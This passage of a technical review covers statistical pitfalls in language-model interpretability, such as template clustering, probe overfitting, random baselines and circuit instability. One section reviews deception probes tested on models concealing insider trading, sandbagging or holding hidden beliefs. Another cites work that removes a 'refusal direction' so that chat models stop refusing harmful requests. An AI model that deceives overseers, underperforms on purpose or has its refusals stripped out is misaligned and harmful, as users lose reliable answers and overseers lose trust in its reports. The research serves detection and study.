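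The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and ρ may differ between components. If it were 0.05, the 1,500 prompts from 15 templates would be equivalent to about 250 independent ones. Values measured in model testing can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of recommendations for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each rule. The intraclass correlation averaged 0.90 across 30 models, so roughly 5,000 questions were equivalent to about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this raised the margin of error at 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Repeated judgements from a model can be just as redundant. In one set of tests, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

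Researchers need this correction only when they generalize from the 15 templates to a larger population of sentence frames. If the claim concerns only those templates and a program draws sentences from them at random, every sentence counts in full. The correction also assumes that the templates are a fair sample of the larger population, which is doubtful when one group of researchers wrote them all to a common plan. A set with one template, such as the greater-than set, gives no information about variation between templates. If ρ were 0.5, that set would count as no more than two independent prompts for the broader claim, however many nouns and years a program filled in.

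### Words are a sample too

Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark described the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, in which researchers generalise from a few words or sentences as if they had tested the whole language. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. Two experimenters want to know whether people handle nouns or verbs better, when in fact there is no difference. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. The first list happens to contain easy nouns, and the second easy verbs. Both experimenters may obtain statistically significant results, in opposite directions, and testing more people will only make each more confident.

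The words should be treated as a *random effect*, a sample whose variation adds to the uncertainty. The mistake is to treat them as a *fixed effect*, which assumes that another choice of words would have given the same result. Clark's summary on a Stanford University web page calls the resulting statistical claims "not just false but often wildly exaggerated". In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments and found that tests allowing for variation among people or among items, but not both, could in extreme cases produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. A test designed to give false positives 5% of the time when there is no real effect would then give them at least half the time.

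Ball and colleagues showed that language models are open to the same problem. They asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in random lists of 20 words, using 500 lists for each version of the question. It answered correctly 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list, and 76.2% when the list came first. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for the first figure, but this margin covers only variation between lists. Replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 29.6%. Using more lists would make each figure more precise, but it would not show how GPT-4 would respond to a third wording.

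Words that fill a template's slots can cause the same difficulty. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's indirect-object set, the 45 prompts about "the keys" are good evidence about that object. But the set has only eight objects, so it provides only eight observations for estimating how often GPT-2 small has trouble with objects in general, no matter how many names and places accompany them.

Researchers who test language models now often correct for such groups with clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends. To calculate one, the researcher adds up the prompts' deviations from the overall mean within each group, squares each group's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of prompts. Suppose two prompts from one template each deviate by +1 and two from another each deviate by −1. Squaring the deviations separately gives a total of 4. Adding them within templates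 first gives 2² + (−2)² = 8, so the standard error is about 1.4 times as large.

The size of the correction varies. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that correcting for clustering tripled the standard error, so the questions provided about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%. Researchers therefore have to measure the correlation in their own data.

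Clustering can also change a conclusion. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trained a model over several rounds and tested it on 889 problems from 25 templates. The average gain in the third round was 5.7 percentage points, but with errors clustered by template, the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in only one of four training runs. The clustered error is a rough estimate with so few templates, so the researchers widened their intervals slightly.

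Nadaf applied the same principle to interpretability by treating each distinct prompt, rather than each answer, as one observation. Some of the experiments generated 50 answers to each of eight questions, so counting every answer separately would have given 400 observations instead of eight. Nadaf also used Holm's correction for multiple tests. Méloux and colleagues report that circuit studies seldom give any estimate of uncertainty.

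### Rare failures

A precise average effect can still hide occasional failures. If a circuit fails on 1% of prompts, a random set of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no failures. Kaur (2026) works through the same problem for safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. To keep the chance of missing a 1% failure rate below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts with no failures. After n prompts with no failures, researchers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, provided the prompts are roughly independent. Testing 299 versions of the same easy sentence would therefore give much weaker evidence.

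Failures are often a matter of degree. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured how far a circuit's output departs from the full model's on each prompt, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They wanted an upper bound on a high percentile of this divergence. If the 95th percentile is below some value, the divergence is below that value on at least 95% of prompts.

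Their method sorts the n measured values from lowest to highest. To bound the p-th percentile, with p written as a fraction, the researcher chooses a safety margin ε and takes the value at rank ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This value is too low only if at least that many measurements fall below the true percentile. Each measurement does so with probability p, so the count follows a binomial distribution, and

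Pr(bound is valid) = F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p),

where F is the binomial cumulative probability. The calculation works for any continuous distribution of errors, including one with a long tail. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list the sample sizes that this requires:

| Percentile | Confidence | Margin ε | Samples needed | Value used as the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 | Largest |
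| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 | 52nd largest |
| 95th | 99% | 0.01 | 2,437 | 98th largest |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 | 6th largest |
| 99th | 99% | 0.005 | 1,736 | 9th largest |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 | 16th largest |

In the first row, the bound is the worst result among 59 prompts. The chance that all 59 fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the bound is valid with just over 95% confidence. But the worst of 59 results may lie far above the percentile it bounds. The 1,282 samples in the second row give the same confidence and a tighter bound, close to the true 96th percentile. Hoeffding's inequality, which is cruder than the exact calculation used here, would require 14,979 samples to do this.

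The samples must again be independent. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, so each prompt appeared in 1,000 of the million pairs. They suggest counting these as 1,000 independent samples, a cautious choice that gives 92% confidence for the 95th percentile at a margin of 0.01. The bound also applies only to the population from which the prompts came. Their indirect-object prompts used eight objects, including a ring, a basketball and a computer, so even a very large sample of those prompts would not show how the circuit behaves with other objects.

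## What goes wrong when a probe is trained on few, similar prompts?

A few dozen independent prompts can be enough to estimate a patching effect, which is a single average. But a linear probe on a layer with 4,096 dimensions has 4,097 parameters to fit, one weight for each dimension and a constant. Researchers often fit them with very little data. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) describes probes trained on about 100 examples per class, and cites other recent work in which a few hundred examples were enough. Whether so few examples are enough depends largely on how much they vary.

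### More weights than prompts

A linear probe multiplies an activation x by a vector of weights w, adds a constant b and picks a class by the sign of the result. To fit n prompts perfectly, it is enough to solve

w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1 to n,

where yᵢ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. These are n equations in d + 1 unknowns, where d is the width of the layer. If n is at most d + 1 and the equations are independent, they have a solution for every choice of labels.

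Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more points. If the points are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie in one hyperplane, the number of labellings that a linear classifier can fit is

2 · [ C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d) ],

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. In a plane, a straight line can separate three points in all 8 possible ways, but four points in only 14 of 16. The formula gives all 2ⁿ labellings up to n = d + 1, and exactly half of them at n = 2(d + 1). On a 4,096-wide layer, a probe can therefore fit any labelling of 4,097 prompts and half of all labellings of 8,194. A researcher could label 200 prompts by tossing a coin and still get a probe with a perfect training score.

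The 200 prompts also leave most of the probe undetermined, because they impose only 200 conditions on its 4,097 parameters. With 3,897 degrees of freedom remaining, two probes can agree on every training prompt and disagree widely on others. The training procedure selects among these probes, usually by favouring small weights. This helps because activations tend to vary mostly along a small share of directions, and a probe needs large weights to use the rest. But small weights don't guarantee that the probe detects the concept the researcher intended.

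### What a held-out test can catch

Researchers guard against memorisation by testing the probe on prompts kept out of training. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss will get only about half of those prompts right. With a small test set, the score is imprecise. A probe that gets 36 of 40 test prompts right has an accuracy of 90%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 96%. With 360 right out of 400, the interval is 87% to 93%. Both intervals assume independent prompts, so they are too narrow if many prompts share a template.

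A larger test set doesn't help if its prompts share a misleading cue with the training prompts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such a cue in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One sparse autoencoder feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts ended in a full stop more often, while the human texts ended in a space more often. Any random split of the dataset puts this cue in both the training and test sets.

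Another of their tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". One feature reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test prompts into French. Testing on more English prompts would not have revealed the problem.

### Random labels and random networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe could have memorised. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task by randomly assigning one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the vocabulary, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. They called the difference between accuracy on the real tags and accuracy on the random ones selectivity.

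| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have scored almost as well by memorising words. Training on fewer sentences improved selectivity on this task, apparently because learning real parts of speech takes less data than memorising arbitrary ones. On a second task, finding the word on which another word grammatically depends, training on fewer sentences greatly reduced accuracy.

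*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that this control task is too unlike language. In real text "love" may be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag.

Researchers can also design a control to test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, so that only position could predict success. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

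This kind of control exposes a cue only if someone thought to test for it. Shuffling all the labels would not have exposed the full stops in ChatGPT's texts, because shuffling breaks the link between label and punctuation along with every other link to the label.

Another baseline keeps the labels and randomises the network. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis did not correct for multiple tests, so it reported brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has similar problems. They gave the language model BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and trained a probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe performed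 above chance on held-out sentences.

A probe can classify the sentiment of reviews even when BERT's weights are random, because the network still turns each word into its own vector, so its activations retain information about which words a review contains. The probe can then learn from the labels that "awful" indicates a negative review. Its accuracy is real, but it isn't evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment in training.

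The remedy that Méloux and colleagues recommend is to apply the same method to B copies of the network, each with fresh random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

One study compared a trained BERT with 20 copies that had random weights. On 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than random guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from them. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer has to beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level. This version of BERT has 12 layers, and with a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests, a layer would need at least 239 copies to be able to pass.

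Méloux and colleagues themselves consider this a very low bar. A trained network that represents the wrong concept can clear it easily.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Probes for truth have often learned a related concept instead. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, using thousands of true and false statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". The probes were small neural networks that read the activations of LLaMA 30B. At the three layers reported, they did well on topics left out of training, but not on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

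| Topic left out of training | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added to the training data both the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other topic. The probes still did little better than guessing. These figures are generous, since each comes from the best of ten probes.

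An accuracy of 37% is well below chance, so the probes had evidently learned a feature that correlates positively with truth in affirmative sentences and negatively in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest close association as one candidate. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. The probability of the text shows a similar pattern. In their statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text was 0.85, compared with −0.63 in the negated versions.

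Marks and Tegmark curated their data with this problem in mind. Each set follows one template on one topic, so it has high semantic purity, but the sets differ in topic and grammar. At one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false city statements was almost perpendicular to the direction for their negations, but the two directions aligned in later layers.

Adding the negated city statements to the training data improved the probes' average accuracy on other sets, mainly because the probes did better on other negated statements. Adding statements of the form "x is smaller than y" to those of the form "x is larger than y" also helped, even though the other sets resembled neither. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on just these two kinds of number comparison scored above 95% on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

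A probe trained on narrow templates can therefore work well beyond them. The improvement came from combining sets in which the unwanted cue points in opposite directions, so that a probe relying on the cue would fail on one of the sets. The result also depends on the model. In LLaMA-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, while in the 70B model they separated along the same direction.

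### Deception probes built from one contrast

Deception probes often start from an even narrower contrast. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues put an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person before a simple factual statement, then train a probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that the original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading. When they trained one on Gemma 2 9B with about 200 facts, its AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten collections of honest and deceptive answers. It was 0.374 on one collection, in which the model is pressured to contradict facts it knows.

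They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. The shares were similar on Llama 3.3 70B, at 71.0% and 4.5%, though they depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. For detecting deception in general, 200 facts with one pair of instructions may therefore be little more useful than one example.

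The activations did contain the necessary information, since probes trained on part of each test collection reached at least 0.993 on the rest in nine cases out of ten. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found a similar gap within a fixed 100-dimensional space, where probes trained on the target data did much better than ordinary probes transferred from other data.

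| Target | Probe from other data | Probe trained on the target, in 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirming | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, reporting | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.606 | 0.869 |

A larger set does not close such gaps if it repeats the same contrast. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on four sizes of Gemma 3 with 1,000 questions, each paired with an honest and a deceptive instruction. On held-out questions, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998. The probe for the largest model scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. Since this probe was nearly perfect on new questions of the original kind, almost all of this error came from the narrow range of training prompts.

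It is also doubtful that these probes detected lies. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had ignored the instruction and answered correctly. The probes identified these examples just as well as the real lies, which suggests they responded to the instruction.

Kumar also tested the probes on text in eight styles, including pirate talk and Shakespearean English, and the probe on the largest model fell to chance. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, its mean AUROC on the other four was 0.983. A little variety evidently fixed this problem, though the test didn't include new kinds of deception.

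von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests in which truth runs against a cue that usually accompanies it. In one of them, a model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", obeys it. A probe that tracks obedience will call the false answer true. The other two tests did the same for the likelihood of the text and the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one test. The researchers then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed all three. As with the negated statements, the training data improved because truth and the cue no longer coincided.

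A probe that detects prompted lies may still do badly on other kinds of deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared models instructed to lie with 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Every activation-based detector did much worse on the trained models.

### How many examples does a probe need?

Learning curves can separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their variety. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 artificial conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The data for each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation. For instruction-following, one kind contained unjustified refusals and another contained replies that contradicted a source the user supplied.

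Checkervarty summarised each curve by its half-gain size, the number of examples at which the probe reaches half of its eventual improvement. The table gives typical values and the share of the improvement that remained when the training set excluded the kind of conversation being tested.

| Concept | Half-gain size, all curves | Half-gain size, training only on the kind tested | Improvement from the other kinds alone |
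|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 22 | 7 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 22 | 7 | 90% |
| Following the instruction | 164 | 11 | About two thirds |

Whatever the concept, it took about ten examples of any single kind of conversation to reach the halfway point. High-stakes situations had so much in common that examples of almost any kind worked for the others, but the ways of failing to follow an instruction had so little in common that a mixed set had to be about five times as large as a set of the matching kind. For that concept, writing a few examples of each kind makes more sense than writing hundreds of one.

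The numbers somewhat overstate how well a probe works when trained on few examples. Checkervarty decided when to stop training by testing each probe on a separate set of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations, so even a probe trained on ten examples had benefited from many more.

Researchers who study rare behaviour may have only a handful of positive examples but plenty of negative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this on spam and on dishonest answers. Using all the available negatives instead of an equal number raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average with 1 to 10 positive examples, but the benefit nearly vanished with 50 to 150. The extra negatives also helped mainly with prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, and did little for a probe trained on spam emails and tested on spam text messages.

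Doubling the number of positive examples by adding spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real examples would have, but increasing the number ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse. Some of the generated messages were nearly identical, and the probes seemed to learn the language model's style.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes trained on scarce data work better when they read a sparse autoencoder's features instead of raw activations. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts, so a probe that reads a few of them might need fewer examples than one that reads thousands of raw activations. Across 113 data sets, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples, the features gave no improvement on average. They also did not help when one class was rare or when the researchers flipped some labels at random.

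### Averages instead of fitted boundaries

A researcher can also avoid fitting weights altogether by subtracting the average activation of one class from the average of the other:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋.

The difference-of-means direction is computed directly from the class means, with no search during training, so it can't be an obscure direction selected just because it happens to separate the classes. With minimal pairs, the subtraction also cancels whatever the two prompts share.

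A difference-of-means probe can still overfit. Suppose that activations varied equally and independently in all 4,096 dimensions, and that a researcher labelled 200 of them at random. Each activation contributes to its own class average, which pulls θ slightly towards it. This pull adds up across the dimensions and places a typical training example about √(4096/200), or 4.5, standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary. Real activations vary in fewer effective dimensions, so the problem is smaller, but a difference of means needs held-out prompts like any other probe. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also compared its difference-of-means probes with random directions and with simple classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens.

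The stronger argument for averages comes from interventions. Suppose truth lies along one direction in the activations and an unrelated feature lies along another that isn't perpendicular to it. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction to cancel the unrelated feature. The tilted direction separates true statements from false ones well, but it may not be the one the model uses.

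Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracting it from those of true ones. They measured how far this shifted the model's output between "true" and "false", where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labeled a false statement true as confidently as it labels true statements, or the reverse. All the test statements were about Spanish vocabulary. The table gives results for LLaMA-2-13B, with false statements first and true ones second.

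| Training statements | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 |
| Larger than | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 |

Directions averaged from one template about cities changed the model's verdicts on a different topic. The truth probes all classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so differences in how their directions affected the model's verdicts did not show up in their accuracy. The advantage over logistic regression was much smaller in LLaMA-2-70B, where the city directions scored 0.58 and 0.89, against 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression.

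Refusal is the best-known case. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues subtracted average activations on 128 harmless instructions from those on 128 harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction stopped 13 chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later work has supported the intervention better than the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues reported in 2025 that several independent directions, and even cones of directions, can control refusal. With a small contrast set, Arditi and colleagues had found one effective direction but not the others.

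A direction that works as an intervention may also fail as a detector. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that success at detecting deception does not always go with success at controlling it. The last row of Marks and Tegmark's results is a similar case. They computed that direction from likely and unlikely text that contained no true or false statements. As a classifier, it did worse than chance on some of the truth sets, but as an intervention it moved the model's verdicts about as much as several of the truth directions did. However, the intervention used Spanish statements in which truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95. It therefore had the same weakness as a held-out test, because its prompts could not distinguish a direction for truth from one for probability.

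## Do ablation results and circuits change when the prompts are drawn again?

Researchers can measure sampling error directly by drawing another set of prompts of the same kind and repeating the analysis. When they do, the list of edges in the circuit often changes considerably, even with about 1,000 prompts in each set, but the circuit's performance can stay almost the same.

### Repeating one search on three tasks

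Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Their three tasks were indirect objects, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, in which the model reads "The worker" or "The workers" and has to continue with a matching verb. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from the original prompts, searched for a circuit in each, and compared the circuits in pairs by their Jaccard index. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

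The search used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates each edge's effect from gradients instead of patching the edges one by one. Gradients measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes, and EAP-IG averages them over several steps between the corrupted input and the clean one. The search then averages each edge's score over all the prompts, takes the 30 edges with the largest absolute scores, and adds more until a path connects the input to the output.

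Across eight combinations of model and task, the bootstrap circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.561 and a mean error of 0.440. Two equal-sized circuits with that index share about 72% of their edges. When the researchers generated entirely new datasets of the same kind, the mean index was 0.790 and the mean error was 0.300.

| Task and model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Error, original data | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
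|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
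| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The averages depend heavily on how small these circuits are. On the original data, GPT-2 small's agreement circuit has a single edge. Because the search continues until a path connects the input to the output, that edge must run straight between them. The circuit's perfect Jaccard index is therefore weak evidence of how stable larger circuits are. The indirect-object circuits in the two Llama models have seven edges each, so replacing one edge lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75.

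Some of the circuits also fail to reproduce the behaviour they are supposed to explain. In the Llama models, the agreement circuits' outputs differ from the full model's on about three quarters or more of the prompts, however the researchers drew the data. When a circuit performs this badly, its instability is better evidence about the search method than about the model.

### How a cut-off magnifies small changes

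A slight change in an edge's average score from one set of prompts to the next can add the edge to the circuit or remove it, because an edge is included only if its score passes a cut-off. If the cut-off is fixed and the sampling errors are roughly normal, the chance that an edge passes depends on how many standard errors its true average lies from the cut-off.

| True average, relative to the cut-off | Selected in a given draw | Selected in both of two draws | Selected in exactly one |
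|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors above | 98% | 96% | 4% |
| 1 standard error above | 84% | 71% | 27% |
| At the cut-off | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 standard error below | 16% | 3% | 27% |
| 2 standard errors below | 2% | Under 0.1% | 4% |

In an invented example, 60 edges are so strong that every draw selects them, and another 80 lie right at the cut-off. A typical circuit contains the 60 strong edges and 40 of the others. Two such circuits share 60 + 80 × 0.25 = 80 edges on average and contain 60 + 80 × 0.75 = 120 between them, for a Jaccard index of about 0.67. The index is this low even though both draws select all the strong edges and give the rest almost the same scores.

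Using more prompts leaves fewer edges uncertain. If the edges' scores are spread evenly around the cut-off, the number of mismatched edges is proportional to the standard error, so four times as many prompts would halve it. Part of the instability comes from scoring edges with a gradient approximation, because gradient scores vary more from prompt to prompt, relative to their mean, than exact edge effects do. Méloux and colleagues found that the approximation tends to underestimate the effects of edges more than it underestimates how much they vary. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean, which is typical of exact effects, gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, while a standard deviation of one and a half times the mean gives 15%.

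Requiring a connected path can amplify the changes. If one edge in a chain drops below the cut-off, the edges that depended on it may no longer be part of a connected path, and the search discards them too.

The circuits vary only within limits, however. In GPT-2 small, the researchers collected 330 circuits while varying the data and several search settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Seven of those edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%.

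### Why did the bootstrap look worse than new datasets?

EAP-IG circuits were much more stable across new datasets than under the bootstrap. Méloux and colleagues interpret the low Jaccard index under the bootstrap as a sign that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample. But new datasets are also new samples, so if sampling error were the whole explanation, the two tests should have given similar results.

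Duplicate prompts are an obvious suspect. A bootstrap sample as large as the original dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts on average, and some of them several times. But duplicates don't make the average scores differ more than they would between new samples. If an edge's effects have a standard deviation of s, its average scores in two new samples of n prompts differ with a variance of

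2s²/n.

For two bootstrap samples of n prompts, the expected variance is

(2s²/n) · (n − 1)/n,

which is almost the same unless n is tiny. The bootstrap is useful precisely because of this match. Duplicates could still affect a selection of edges a little differently from an average, but it is hard to see how they could lower the Jaccard index from 0.86 to 0.39, as happened with Llama's indirect-object circuits.

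The errors on the original data suggest another explanation. Before any resampling, Llama's indirect-object circuit disagreed with the full model on 65% of prompts. The bootstrap circuits had nearly the same error, while those from new datasets had an error of only 15%. The instruction-tuned model shows the same pattern. Drawing prompts with replacement therefore evidently did not cause the high error. For this task, the researchers used both an existing dataset and a program that generates prompts. If the bootstrap samples came from the existing dataset and the new datasets came from the program, which seems likely, the difference in error may be due to the kind of prompt rather than the resampling method.

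Dataset size may explain some of the remaining gap. On greater-than, the Llama circuits had similar errors under both methods, but the Jaccard index was 0.42 with bootstrapping and 0.74 with new datasets. If mismatches shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, the new datasets would have to be about seven times as large to account for this gap alone. The researchers do not report the sizes, so the explanation remains open. The bootstrap average of 0.561 is a reason for caution about this search on these datasets, but the difference between 0.561 and 0.790 does not measure the harm done by bootstrapping. The bootstrap average also cannot be compared directly with the 0.799 reported for paraphrased prompts, because that figure leaves out the agreement task.

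### Can better scores make circuits more stable?

Wu and colleagues kept the gradient approach but changed the way it weights the steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. Divide the path between the two inputs into K equal steps. Let aₖ be an activation's value at step k, and gₖ the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change:

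(a_K − a₀) · (1/K) · Σ gₖ, for k = 0 to K − 1.

Their alternative, conductance, multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs during that step:

Σ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ), for k = 0 to K − 1.

The two formulas agree if the activation changes at a constant rate, but activations rarely do. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1.0 in the second, with a gradient of 1 in the first step and 5 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change, which gives a score of 3 × 1 = 3. Conductance gives 1 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.4, which is how much the output would change if it depended on this activation alone. EAP-IG overrates the activation because the output is most sensitive to it in the second step, when the activation changes little.

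If the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance provably ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching would, but the EAP-IG score may not. The residual stream is such a sum, but later layers process it non-additively, so the proof does not guarantee the right ranking in a real transformer.

To test the stability of the new scores, they generated roughly 10,000 prompts for each of the same three tasks and drew four subsets of 1,000 without replacement. They ran both methods on each subset in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, handling each template separately. Circuits based on conductance overlapped across subsets at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. The conductance circuits were also about as faithful, so the extra stability did not come from repeatedly choosing the same irrelevant edges. Duplicate prompts and mixed templates can't explain the instability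 that remained, because each subset contained no duplicates and only one template.

Another option is to look for larger units. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) searched for the attention heads, MLP blocks and whole attention layers that models use to answer a question from a supplied passage. Their set has 1,000 factual questions, each with a passage written by Llama-3-70B. They replaced the true answer in each passage with a plausible false one, for instance moving Seattle's Space Needle to New York, so that a model relying on the passage would give a different answer from one relying on memory. The passages vary too much in length and content to fit templates. They patched only at the last position, because the information there is crucial in determining the next token.

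Basu and colleagues ranked the components by how far patching lowered the probability of the answer, then kept the smallest group from the top of the list that reached a chosen score when patched together. Ten attention heads were enough for a score above 0.95 when the model answered from the passage, but a comparably high score took more than 30 when it answered from memory. A list dominated by a few strong heads should change less when the prompts are drawn again than a long list of weak ones, because fewer heads lie near the cut-off. However, a list of heads doesn't show which connections between them matter.

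### When one prompt gives an absurd score

A circuit that is faithful on average can still have scores that vary widely between individual prompts. Wu and colleagues traced the worst cases to the denominator of the faithfulness formula, which in their version is the change in the full model's output between the corrupted and the clean prompt. They report unfaithfulness, the distance of the faithfulness score from 1.

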